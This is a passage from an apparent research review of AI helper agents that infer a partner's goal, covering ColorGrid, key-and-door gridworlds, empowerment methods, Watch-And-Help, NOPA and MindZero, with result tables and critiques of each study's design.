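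The known-goal runs help to explain why. In the +1/−1 setting, even when both agents knew the colour, they had a joint score of −0.7 if the full penalty applied from the start of training. When the penalty was phased in, they scored 48.8. (Both figures are for agents that also had to predict the goal colour as an extra training task. Without that task, the phased penalty gave 32.8.) With the goal hidden, phasing in the penalty wasn't enough, and the helper stopped collecting blocks once the penalty began to rise. Hiding the colour makes the game harder for IPPO, but much of the difficulty is in learning from rare rewards.

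Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. They varied the chance of a switch at each step from 0% to 75% and found little difference in reward. The main agent's last block reveals the goal completely at 0% and almost nothing at 75%, so a helper that was paying attention to the main agent should have done far better at 0%.

In ColorGrid, the helper needs to know the goal but hardly needs to coordinate, which is almost the reverse of Overcooked-AI. The two agents collect blocks side by side without having to wait for each other or hand anything over.

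### Keys, doors and when to commit

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) studies a helper that opens doors for a main agent in a grid of rooms with coloured doors and matching keys. The helper has to fit its work into the main agent's plan without knowing which of two to six possible locations the main agent wants to reach. In one example, the main agent sets off towards the blue key, which it needs for only one of the two possible goals. After a few steps, the helper's belief in that goal rises from 50% to about 80%. The helper fetches the key and opens the blue door, and the main agent arrives after 11 steps instead of the 17 it would need alone.

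The method has two parts, which run at every step:

1. The helper works out which keys and doors the main agent would need for each goal, and in what order. It compares the main agent's path so far with the shortest path to each of these subtasks. A detour of Δ steps multiplies the weight of a subtask by exp(−Δ), so two wasted steps reduce it to about 14%. The helper combines these weights into a probability for each goal. Whenever someone picks up a key or opens a door, it starts comparing paths afresh, with its current beliefs as the new prior.
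2. For each subtask the helper could do itself, it calculates how many steps this would save the main agent under each goal, and averages the savings using the goal probabilities. It then starts on the subtask with the highest average.

The helper can choose which door to open without being certain of the goal. In an invented example, opening the blue door saves 6 steps if the goal is red and none if it is green, while opening the red door saves 8 steps if the goal is green and none if it is red. If the two goals are equally likely, the red door is better, saving an average of 4 steps against 3 for the blue door. If the red goal is 80% likely, the blue door is better, saving an average of 4.8 steps against 1.6.

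Shen and colleagues compared this helper with four others on 500 randomly generated tasks. The table gives the average number of steps each helper saved.

| Helper | 2 goals | 4 goals | 6 goals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 1.86 | 5.21 | 5.90 | 4.13 |
| Same choice of subtasks, but treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 13.29 | 12.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 |
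| Commits to the likeliest goal after six actions | 11.44 | 13.78 | 8.08 | 9.93 |
| Commits when a goal passes a threshold | 14.53 | 13.84 | 10.53 | 12.03 |
| Full method | 14.42 | 17.01 | 11.57 | 13.71 |

The second helper is the most useful comparison because it differs from the full method only in never inferring the goal. It still achieved 74% of the full method's saving, presumably because some doors lie on the way to several goals and are worth opening whichever goal is the real one. Goal inference saved the other 3.57 steps on average, but only about 1 step when there were two goals.

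Inferring the goal and then committing to it was hardly better than not inferring it, and sometimes worse. The helper that committed after six actions saved slightly less than the one that inferred nothing. The threshold helper did better, but it committed once a goal's probability was only 5 percentage points above an even split. With six goals, it would commit at about 22% and never reconsider. The main agent could easily trigger this by walking past one goal on the way to another, so the full method's lead over this helper may be partly due to a badly chosen threshold.

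The size of these savings relative to the whole task is uncertain because Shen and colleagues give the main agent's average without help as 40.04 steps in one table and 54.55 in another, but list the same savings in both. Even with the full method, the helper saved at least one step in only 65% of tasks.

Shen and colleagues also made the main agent less predictable by replacing some of its moves with random ones. When half of its moves were random, it needed 143.84 steps alone, 78.26 with the helper that infers nothing and 76.18 with the full method. Help became much more valuable, but goal inference accounted for only 3% of the steps saved. The threshold helper was slightly faster than the full method when 40% of moves were random (64.11 steps against 65.35), although Shen and colleagues state that their method was the best at every level of noise.

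The work was motivated partly by a conflict between learning about people and helping them. A helper that stays near a person may predict their goal more accurately, while one that moves away may be able to do more for them. The experiments don't test this conflict, because the helper sees the whole grid from wherever it stands. It can even walk through walls. Limiting the helper's field of view, as OvercookedV2 does for its cooks, would introduce the conflict.

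Averaging over goals can also fail when the helper's beliefs about the goal are wrong. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on the same beliefs in Doors, Keys & Gems, another grid game with locked doors. One takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. The other samples a goal according to its probability and acts as if it were the true one. In the one problem where the helper's inferences were inaccurate, the first approach failed, while the second sometimes helped because it occasionally sampled the right goal.

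### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers doubt that a helper needs to infer goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people may act against their own goals, change them or not know them, and that a helper can do harm if it is slightly wrong about what someone wants. It proposes a helper that tries to increase the person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions affect what happens next. For example, moving an obstacle out of someone's way increases their empowerment wherever they are going.

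The measure is the mutual information between the person's current action a and a later state s⁺, given the present state s:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ].

Empowerment is zero if the person's choice makes no difference to the future, and it grows as different actions lead to more clearly different outcomes. The time between the current state s and the future state s⁺ is random, so the measure covers both short-term and long-term effects. The helper learns to maximise the discounted sum of empowerment. An earlier method, *AvE* (2020), adds an empowerment term to the helper's general reward, such as one for avoiding collisions. *AvE* estimates empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states vary, which becomes difficult in large environments. The newer method learns from the person's actual behaviour which future states tend to follow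 which actions.

This measure leaves out which outcome the person wants, as a small example shows. A person stands in a hall with a locked door on either side and, over many episodes, tries each door half of the time. While both doors are locked, her choice has no effect one move ahead, so the measure is 0 bits. If the helper unlocks the left door, her choice decides whether she ends up in the left room or stays in the hall, which is 1 bit. Unlocking only the right door, or both doors, also gives 1 bit. The helper therefore has a reason to unlock a door but no reason to prefer the one she needs today. If she always tried the left door, the measure would be zero whatever the helper did, because her actions would not vary.

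Greater empowerment provably guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward if the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable and that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Household goals are unlikely to be spread evenly, since people want plates on tables much more often than on the floor. The guarantee also covers only the average over goals, so the helper could still do poorly on a particular one.

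*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that its new method outperformed earlier ones in a grid with obstacles and could also assist in Overcooked, even though nobody rewarded the helper for making soup. The Overcooked result is weak evidence against goal inference because soup is the only food to make in that game. Onions, dishes and pots have no other use, so almost anything that gives the person more influence also brings the next soup closer.

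A game with competing goals would be a harder test. In the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, a helper that doesn't know which dish the person wants could still prepare the meat and the first unit of bread, which both dishes need. After that, the sandwich needs more bread and the soup needs tomatoes, so the helper can't choose sensibly without some idea of what the person wants.

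## Learning a goal from one demonstration in Watch-And-Help

Goals also compete in an ordinary home, where a wine glass may belong on the dinner table or in the dishwasher, and a helper that guesses wrong makes extra work. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) is a two-stage test built around such goals. In the Watch stage, the helper receives a recording of the main agent doing a task alone. In the Help stage, both agents start in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and the helper must help the main agent reach the same goal in as few steps as possible. The helper sees the true goals during training, but in the test it must infer the goal from the recording alone.

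### The apartments and the goals

The test takes place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator with seven furnished apartments, two of which appear only in the Help stage of the tests. Both agents act at the same time. They can walk up to a metre per step, open and close containers, and pick up and put down objects. An agent has 167 possible actions per step on average. It sees the objects in its own room, except those inside closed containers. The simulator can produce camera images, but the helpers tested here received a list of the visible objects and how they were arranged, so they didn't need to recognise objects in images.

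A goal is a set of predicates with counts. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1" means that two plates and one wine glass must be on the dinner table, and it doesn't matter which plates. Each goal has 2 to 8 predicates, from 30 types that belong to five activities.

| Activity | Types | What the main agent may want |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 4 | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table |
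| Wash dishes | 4 | The same four things in the dishwasher |
| Put away groceries | 7 | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge |
| Prepare a meal | 8 | The same seven things, or a coffee pot, on the dinner table |
| Read a book | 7 | To hold a book, to sit on the sofa, and to have cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice or wine on the coffee table |

Twelve kinds of object have to be moved, and only the coffee pot has a single possible destination. The others each have two or three, so a helper can't tell where an apple should go from the apple alone. If the helper takes it to the wrong place, the main agent has to fetch it back, so wrong help creates extra work for the main agent, which it did not in the doorman game.

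### The planner that plays the main agent

The main agent knows which objects exist but not where they are. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates a probability for each possible location of each object. At the start, all locations are equally likely. If it opens a cabinet and finds an apple but no wine glass, it rules out the cabinet for the glass.
2. It imagines one complete arrangement of the apartment that fits these probabilities, and keeps to it until an observation contradicts it.
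3. It chooses a sequence of subgoals, such as putting plate 12 on table 31, with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible sequences in simulation and concentrates on the promising ones.
4. It works backwards from the first subgoal until it reaches an action that it can take now, and takes it.

Puig and colleagues added a rule that makes the agent close containers it has finished with, as people usually do. Eight people then watched videos of the planner and of human players doing the same tasks, and rated how human the behaviour looked. The planner averaged 3.38 out of 5 and the human players 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some raters noticed that the planner occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order.

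The planner makes a new plan at every step, so it reacts to whatever the helper changes. But it doesn't account for what the helper is trying to do, and it never chooses an action to make its own goal clearer.

### Tasks and scores

There are 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. Every test goal combines predicates in a way that did not occur in training. Each goal in the first test set comes from a single activity, while each goal in the second mixes two, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. An episode ends when the whole goal is complete, or fails after 250 steps. Puig and colleagues ran every test task five times.

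Besides the success rate, Watch-And-Help mainly reports the speedup, which is again the number of steps the main agent takes alone divided by the number the two agents take together, minus one. (The paper's formula labels the denominator as the helper's episode length, but the accompanying text makes clear that it is the length with both agents working.) A third measure combines speed and success. It subtracts 0.004 points for each step and adds 1 for completing the goal, so a task finished in 100 steps scores 0.6 and a failed one scores −1.

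### Reading the demonstration

The helper's goal inference model processes the recording step by step and combines the results into one summary. From this summary, 30 classifiers each estimate the count for one type of predicate. A count of zero means that the predicate isn't part of the goal. Puig and colleagues trained the model on labelled recordings, including 5,303 made only for this purpose.

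They measured precision, the share of inferred predicates that were correct, and recall, the share of true predicates that the model found.

| What the model received | Test goals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in the recording | One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The final state only | One activity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The main agent's actions | One activity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Every state in the recording | Two activities | 0.68 | 0.64 |
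| Chance level | One activity | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The final state doesn't show which objects the main agent moved. If it has three plates on the table, one of them may have been there from the start. The list of actions leaves little to infer, since picking up a plate and putting it on the dinner table corresponds almost directly to the predicate. The near-perfect result in the third row therefore shows that the recording contains almost all the information about the goal. The errors in the first row come from the model's difficulty in extracting that information from a sequence of states.

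False predicates are also more harmful than missed ones, because they may lead the helper to carry off an object that the main agent needs. If the model misses a predicate, the main agent does that part of the job itself, as it would without a helper. With states as input, the model misses only one true predicate in 25, but about one in seven of those it reports is false.

The planner that controls the main agent also produced the recordings, according to the documentation Puig and colleagues published with their code. The model therefore learned to interpret one very consistent demonstrator. The results don't show how well it would interpret people, who take detours and change their minds.

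The model did much worse when goals mixed two activities. About a third of the predicates it inferred were false, and it missed more than a third of the true ones. Puig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the combinations it saw in training. That is, it had partly learned to recognise the activity and fill in the usual objects, which fails when someone puts away the groceries and washes the dishes in the same episode.

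### Helping with the true goal, an inferred goal or a random one

For the Help stage, Puig and colleagues built several helpers, each of which chooses a subgoal and then works out the actions to reach it. One helper uses a planner for both steps, much like the main agent's. The hybrid helper learned to choose subgoals through reinforcement learning but uses a planner for its actions, and a third helper learned both steps. Puig and colleagues published the results on single activities as a chart, so the table shows only how the helpers compare.

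| Helper | Goal it works towards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The true goal | Best of these helpers |
| Planner | Inferred from the recording | Effective help |
| Hybrid | Inferred from the recording | Effective help |
| Fully learned | Inferred from the recording | No better than random actions |
| Random actions | None | No significant difference from the main agent alone |
| Planner | A random goal | Counterproductive |

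The most informative comparison is between the same planner with an inferred goal and with a random one, because only the goal differs. The planner helps when its goal is inferred and does harm when its goal is random, so the helper needs a reasonably accurate goal to succeed.

The run with the true goal is harder to interpret because the helper also received the main agent's current plan and avoided whatever subgoal the main agent was about to pursue. The helper's advantage therefore came from knowing both what the main agent wanted and what it would do next. Knowing the main agent's next step would help even if both agents had known the goal from the start, as in Overcooked-AI. Measuring the effect of goal uncertainty alone would require giving the helper the true goal without the plan.

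The fully learned helper failed because it couldn't put objects where they belonged, a problem unrelated to goals. It chose its subgoals with the same learned policy as the hybrid helper and usually picked up the right object.

With a random goal, the helper often undid the main agent's work. The two agents conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those involving putting away groceries or preparing a meal. The rate is probably higher for these tasks because the food can go in more places than the tableware. In one episode, the helper wrongly inferred that a wine glass belonged in the dishwasher, while the main agent's goal was to put it on the dinner table. Each kept moving the glass back until time ran out.

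Some of this harm comes from the simulated partner. A person in the same situation completed the task by laying the rest of the table first and then going back to the glass. The planner playing the main agent can't detect that the helper has a different goal, so it keeps competing for the glass. A random goal may therefore look more harmful here than it would with a real person.

### When the goal mixes two activities

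On the second test set, the main agent alone completed 95.4% of its tasks. With the best helper, the planner using inferred goals, the pair was faster on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but completed only 88.6% of the tasks.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the tasks take. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that every successful task becomes faster by the average amount, the helper lowers the combined score from about 0.53 to 0.48 on a task that takes the main agent 100 steps alone. The scores with and without the helper are equal at about 150 steps, and the helper improves the score only on longer tasks.

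Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on this test set to less accurate goal recognition. This is plausible, given how many false predicates the helper was working from. But on these tasks they tested only the main agent alone and the planner with inferred goals. They didn't test the planner with the true goal, so they can't rule out that two activities at once are harder to plan and coordinate even when the helper knows the goal.

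### Why random actions sometimes help

A helper that acts at random, without knowing the goal, sometimes makes the main agent faster, mainly by opening containers. When the main agent sees inside an open cabinet, it updates its beliefs about where things are and has one less place to search. In an example from Puig and colleagues' conference slides, the main agent is looking for wine. The helper opens a cabinet with a bottle in it, and the main agent walks over and takes the bottle.

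For example, suppose a glass is equally likely to be in any of four closed cupboards. A main agent that checks them one by one opens 2.5 on average. If the helper has already opened one at random and the main agent can see inside, the glass is in plain view one time in four. Otherwise, the main agent has three cupboards left to check and opens two on average. The overall average is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the helper saves the main agent one opening on average without knowing that anyone wants a glass.

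Over the 100 tasks, random help did not differ significantly from no help (p = 0.17), so any average benefit was small or absent. But a helper with a goal also opens containers as it searches, and some of its speedup may come from opening them rather than from moving the right objects.

The helper can also mislead the main agent. In another example from the slides, the main agent wants to put two apples and a cupcake in the fridge. It remembers seeing an apple in a cabinet and goes back for it, but the helper has already taken it. The planning helper also sometimes blocks the main agent's path, because it plans which objects to move but not the exact routes. Both problems can occur even when the helper knows the goal perfectly.

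### How much goal inference the second stage requires

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, says the two-stage design checks through collaboration whether the helper has understood the goal. The harm done by random goals partly supports this. But the fully learned helper had the same goal model as the successful helpers and still failed, so a helper can do poorly in the Help stage even when it has understood the goal well. The precision and recall from the Watch stage measure that understanding more directly.

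Unlike a test with a single score, the design shows whether a helper fails at recognising the goal or at acting on it. The change of apartment also prevents the helper from copying what it saw. If the main agent took the plates from a kitchen cabinet in the recording, they may now be in another room. The helper has to remember that the goal was two plates on the table, then work out a new way to get them there.

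Watch-And-Help removes the conflict between watching and helping because the helper watches before any steps are counted. In the worked example with two tables, the pair needed two more steps when the helper watched first than when it helped correctly at once. In Watch-And-Help, the number of steps with watching (w) equals the number with correct help (c), so the threshold in the formula for when watching is worthwhile becomes 1. Watching is then worthwhile however confident the helper already is, and the helper never has to decide when it knows enough to act.

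The rules allow the helper to keep inferring the goal during the Help stage. If the helper puts a glass in the dishwasher and the main agent takes it out again, that is strong evidence that the inferred goal is wrong, and Puig and colleagues call for helpers that can use such evidence. But each of their own helpers settles on a goal after the recording and keeps it to the end, so the Help stage mostly tests planning and coordination with a goal that may be wrong.

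If a helper inferred goals from actions, almost all of its predicates for single activities would be right from the start, so being able to revise its goal would make little difference. Goals that mix two activities would be a better test of that ability, because even a fairly good model still makes many mistakes on them.

Some later work uses the household tasks without the demonstration. *STEP Planner* (2025) uses WAH-NL, a version that describes each task in a written instruction, to test a method for breaking long tasks into subgoals. A high score on WAH-NL is evidence that an agent can plan well from instructions, but not that it can infer a goal from someone's behaviour. In Online Watch-And-Help, by Puig and colleagues, the helper still has to infer the goal, but does so while the main agent is already working towards it.

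## Inferring the goal while helping in Online Watch-And-Help

Puig and colleagues introduced Online Watch-And-Help in 2023, with the same simulator and actions as the original Watch-And-Help. The helper gets no demonstration, and watching uses up time it could spend helping, so it has to decide when it knows enough to act.

Online Watch-And-Help also changes what the agents can see. In the original test, both agents had to search for objects. Here both know where everything is, and only the goal is hidden from the helper. The helper can no longer speed up the search by opening cupboards at random. The main agent's movements also become more informative, because an agent that knows where the forks are walks straight to them. Since the helper sees the whole apartment from any room, it doesn't have to stay near the main agent to learn from it.

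### Which objects, how many and where

Puig and colleagues draw each goal from one of five household tasks.

| Task | What the main agent wants | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 1 to 3 each of plates, forks and one type of glass (water or wine), on the kitchen table or coffee table | 12 |
| Fill the dishwasher | 3 to 7 items in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
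| Stock the fridge | 3 to 7 items in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | 1 to 3 each of salmon, apples and one dessert (cupcake or pudding), on the kitchen table, coffee table or stove | 18 |
| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

The helper may not know which objects the main agent needs, how many, or where they should go. A plate could go on either table or in the dishwasher, and a salmon in the fridge, on the stove or on either table. But all the objects in a task go to the same place, so the first one the main agent puts down shows where the rest go.

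The problem is easier than the total of 661 goals suggests. The dishwasher and the fridge account for 630 of them, and many of these differ only by an item or two. For example, 205 of the 315 fridge goals include at least one apple, so a helper that has inferred only that the main agent is stocking the fridge already has a good reason to bring an apple. If the five tasks are equally likely, and so are the goals within each task, the goal has an entropy of 7.2 bits, compared with 9.4 bits for 661 equally likely goals. The goal is still far more uncertain than in the kitchen and grid games.

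### How NOPA narrows down the goals

The method that Puig and colleagues built for this test is called NOPA, short for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance. It keeps a set of possible goals and updates it as follows:

1. A neural network compares the current state of the apartment with the starting state and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the main agent would do over the next 15 steps if that were its goal.
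3. Each time the main agent acts, the helper discards the proposals whose predicted plans don't include that action.
4. When no proposals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new goals.

The helper estimates a predicate's probability as the share of remaining proposals that include it. This is a crude version of the Bayesian update in the assistance game, because each of the main agent's actions either keeps or eliminates a proposal, whereas Bayes' rule would make the proposal more or less likely. A single detour by the main agent can therefore eliminate the true goal, although the network may propose it again later.

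The network learned from up to 6,000 episodes in which the main agent worked alone. It uses only the first and current states because a helper changes the order of events, and a network that relied on the whole sequence might fail once someone was helping.

In one episode, the main agent is setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 it walks towards the dishwasher, so the helper discards goals that involve the apples and salmon nearby. At step 8 the main agent takes a fork. The helper is now confident that the main agent is setting a table for at least one person, and goes to fetch a plate. The helper doesn't learn which table it is until step 10, when the main agent heads for the kitchen table. It works out the number of people from what the main agent does next.

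This inference is easier with the simulated partner than it would be with a person. NOPA predicts the main agent's behaviour using the same planner that controls that agent, so its model of the partner (π_M in the assistance game) is almost exactly right.

### Help that suits several goals

At every step the helper considers a range of subgoals, such as "plate on kitchen table" or "main agent holding a plate". It takes them from the goals it still considers possible, from the main agent's predicted plans, and from the starting state of the apartment. With the weights that Puig and colleagues used, the value of a subgoal e is

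V(e) = p(e) × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − L_H − 5 × (added change).

Here p(e) is the probability that the subgoal will be needed, L_M is the number of steps the main agent would take to reach it, and L_H is the number the helper would take. The last term measures how much further the subgoal would move the apartment from its starting state.

Suppose that the helper knows the main agent wants a plate, but the two tables are equally likely. With invented numbers, and leaving out the last term for now, its options are:

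| Subgoal | Probability it is needed | Steps saved | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plate on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Hand the plate to the main agent | 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Handing over the plate saves fewer steps, but it helps whichever table is the main agent's goal. Putting the plate on the kitchen table is better only when 20p − 10 > 8, so the helper must be more than 90% sure of the goal.

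The helper can also wait under this formula, because a fact about the starting state that is still true takes no steps to achieve and changes nothing, so its value is 0. If moving the plate counts as one change, the last term reduces the two values in the table to −5 and 3. The helper would still hand over the plate, but if the main agent were out of reach, the helper would do better to stay where it is.

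The same term gives the helper a reason to put back objects it picked up by mistake. Without the term, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment, but the speedup was only slightly lower.

The planner treats a plate on the wrong table as merely useless, when it may be harmful. It also doesn't account for what it could learn by waiting, so it waits only when no action looks worthwhile at that moment.

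### Comparing NOPA with other helpers

Puig and colleagues tested the helpers on 100 episodes in two unfamiliar apartments. NOPA had a higher speedup than every other helper that didn't know the goal. The helper that knew the goal had a speedup of 1.29.

Two of the other helpers use the known-goal helper's planner, which is simpler than NOPA's and plans for a single goal. One works towards the goal to which the network assigns the highest probability at each step, and the other towards a random goal chosen at the start. Comparing these two with the known-goal helper isolates the effect of the goal.

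NOPA beat the helper that follows the most likely goal, and its lead was larger when the network had learned from only 300 episodes and was less accurate. Puig and colleagues attribute this to considering several goals at once. But NOPA also rejects goals that don't fit the main agent's actions and chooses its subgoals differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed. In two more specific tests, NOPA was significantly slower at helping when it no longer rejected goals, and did worse when it drew its proposals at random instead of taking them from the network.

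Puig and colleagues also tested a helper based on empowerment, which doesn't infer the goal. At each step it sampled goals at random and pursued the subgoal that the most plans had in common. Its speedup was low, and they conclude that effective help requires goal inference. That is plausible in a home where a plate can go to three places, but the helper was a weak version of empowerment because it counted shared subgoals and never measured how much the main agent's actions affect the future. The learned method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measures this, but it appeared a year later.

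### Training a language model to guess the goal

Zhang and colleagues presented MindZero at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. It replaces NOPA's network with a language model that lists possible goals and gives each a probability. Its training data doesn't include the true goals. Instead, the model earns a reward when its list explains what the main agent did:

R = Σ qᵢ × log[ P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ,

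where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to goal i. For household tasks, a much larger language model estimates how likely the actions are under each goal and how plausible the goal is in the first place. An apple in the dishwasher, for instance, gets a very low score. The second sum is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

To see why the bonus matters, suppose two goals are equally plausible at first, and the main agent's actions have a probability of 0.4 under goal A and 0.1 under goal B. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The table shows the reward for three answers, calculated with natural logarithms.

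| Probability given to A / B | Reward | Reward without the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 80% / 20% | −1.39 | −1.89 |
| 50% / 50% | −1.61 | −2.30 |

The bonus is needed for the correct answer to earn the highest reward, because without it the model does best by claiming to be certain even though the evidence is ambiguous.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, does this kind of reasoning at the time of use. A language model proposes what a person might want or believe, then estimates how well each possibility explains their actions. If the answer is too uncertain, the method adds variables or looks further back in time. MindZero shifts most of this work into training. On two-choice questions about people in a simulated home, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answered 54.7% correctly with AutoToM and 72.7% with MindZero, using about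 7% as much computation with MindZero as with AutoToM. Zhang and colleagues considered AutoToM too slow to test as a helper.

### Results in the household

In their version of Online Watch-And-Help, Zhang and colleagues combined every model with NOPA's planner, so the differences between the rows below come from the goals each model proposed. A simulated partner controlled the main agent.

| Source of the goals | Speedup |
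|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero | 19.1% |
| The same, with only one possible goal at a time | 10.3% |
| The same, without the entropy bonus | 5.2% |
| The same, without judging whether goals are plausible | 17.0% |

The drop from 19.1% to 10.3% is the clearest evidence in either paper that a helper benefits from considering several goals, because the planner, the base model and the tasks stay the same. NOPA's formula may explain the drop. If the helper considers only one goal, every predicate in that goal has a probability of 1. In the plate example, putting the plate on the kitchen table would then be worth 20 − 10 = 10, more than the 8 for handing it over, so the helper would carry the plate to a table that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

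The lead over Gemini-3-Flash is too small to mean much. The test had only 16 episodes, each run three times, and Gemini-3-Flash would close the gap by improving 22 percentage points in just one of them. One of the two test apartments also appears in the list of training apartments, although Zhang and colleagues state that the training and test apartments were different. The benefit of training also depended on the base model. A small Llama model improved only from 2.3% to 4.3%, probably because it first had to learn the output format from another model's rather poor guesses.

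The large models ran without extended reasoning, as a helper has to decide what to do at every step. This may have hurt their performance, because extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the two-choice household questions from 65.0% to 73.5%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### Why the two sets of speedups are not comparable

Both papers calculate speedup in the same way, so the known-goal result of 1.29 is 129% on MindZero's scale. A task that takes 100 steps alone would take about 44 steps at that speedup and about 84 at MindZero's 19.1%. The two figures come from different test episodes, so the gap between them doesn't reliably show how far MindZero falls short of what is possible. Zhang and colleagues left out the snack task, and they measured the main agent's time alone with the helper standing still in the apartment, where it could get in the way.

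The two papers also differ on what the agents can see. Puig and colleagues make everything visible to both agents, while Zhang and colleagues list partial observability as one of the difficulties of the household tasks. Yet the sample prompt from Zhang and colleagues gives the model the contents of the fridge, the microwave and the cabinets before the main agent has opened any of them. Perhaps only the main agent has to search. If so, the main agent would take longer when working alone, and it would be harder to infer its goal from how it moves around the apartment.

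A known-goal control on the same 16 episodes would settle how close 19.1% is to the maximum, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

### Changing guesses in the Construction gridworld

Zhang and colleagues also tested MindZero in Construction, a 10 × 10 grid with eight coloured objects and up to 20 obstacles. The main agent wants to put two particular objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible goals. It picks up the nearer object and carries it to the other one. While carrying an object, it pauses after each move. It also takes a random action 15% of the time. At every step, the language model outputs two possible pairs and their probabilities. The helper then chooses the action with the best average result across both pairs, and usually goes for the object it expects the main agent to leave until later.

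Training raised the speedup from 1.4% to 23.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from −0.1% to 24.5% for one with 8 billion. Among the large models, Qwen3-VL-235B reached only 1.0%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at zero because their guesses kept changing.

A model can learn something about the goal even if its speedup is zero. Gemini-3-Flash was right 68% of the time when choosing between two possible answers about the same gridworld. But a helper needs guesses that stay stable long enough for it to reach an object. In the household tests, an algorithm carried the possible goals over from one step to the next, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this in the gridworld. Averaging the guesses over a few steps might have made the large models more useful. GPT-5.2 had a more basic problem, since it answered only 50.7% of the questions correctly, which is about chance,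 with or without extended reasoning.

The trained models also had two advantages over the other models. Their prompts included the rule that the main agent always picks up the nearer object first and an instruction to list the objects in that order, while the other models' prompts included neither. They had also trained on 1,000 episodes in this gridworld, with a planner calculating how likely the main agent's actions were under each goal, so they had learned how this main agent behaves, while the other models were seeing it for the first time.

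### Goals outside the current task

Every episode of Online Watch-And-Help is a single task with no history. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) see this as a general limitation of helpers that infer a goal and then plan towards it. Such helpers need a list of possible goals and examples labelled with the true goal. They often become confident too late to be useful. They also ignore habits, so they can't prepare someone's usual 8 a.m. coffee before that person starts making it.

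NOPA partly avoids the delay by handing over objects before it has inferred where they belong. MindZero doesn't use the labels, although its prompt still lists the five types of task. Neither can learn a person's habits in this environment, because a new episode includes no information about what the same person did on previous days.

Patel and Chernova also criticise tests with simulated people who don't adapt to the robot. The main agent in Online Watch-And-Help replans when the helper moves something, but it never comes to rely on the helper. After a few shared meals, a person, by contrast, might fetch only the forks and leave the plates to the helper.

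## Household helping with vague requests, impaired partners or shared goals

In both versions of Watch-And-Help, the main agent never speaks and could do every step of the task itself. Four later household benchmarks each change one of these conditions. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) lets the person ask for help, but in words too vague to identify the object they want. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the main agent disabilities that the helper has to discover along with the goal. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC; Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) has a similar setup but uses camera images instead of lists of objects. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), which gives both agents the goal and lets them talk.

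| Benchmark | Simulator | What the helper doesn't know | Test set | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandMeThat | A text-only home with about 230 objects | The person's goal and which object they mean | 1,000 episodes (5,827 in version 2) | Requests fulfilled |
| Smart Help | AI2-THOR kitchens | The main agent's current step and what it is unable to do | 14 pairs of task and disability, in 10 kitchens | Tasks completed within 30 steps |
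| CHAIC | ThreeDWorld houses and streets | Which objects the partner wants and the partner's physical limits | 12 episodes for each of 8 tasks | Wanted objects delivered |
| C-WAH | VirtualHome-Social, as in Watch-And-Help | Where objects are and what the partner will do next | 10 episodes | Steps to finish |

### Working out what "that one" means

In HandMeThat, a program plays the person. It takes an average of about 15 actions towards a goal, then stops and asks for something. The helper reads the list of actions and the request, and has up to 40 actions to do what the person asked. Wan and colleagues took the goals from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of household activities described by people, and turned them into 69 templates that can produce more than 300,000 tasks.

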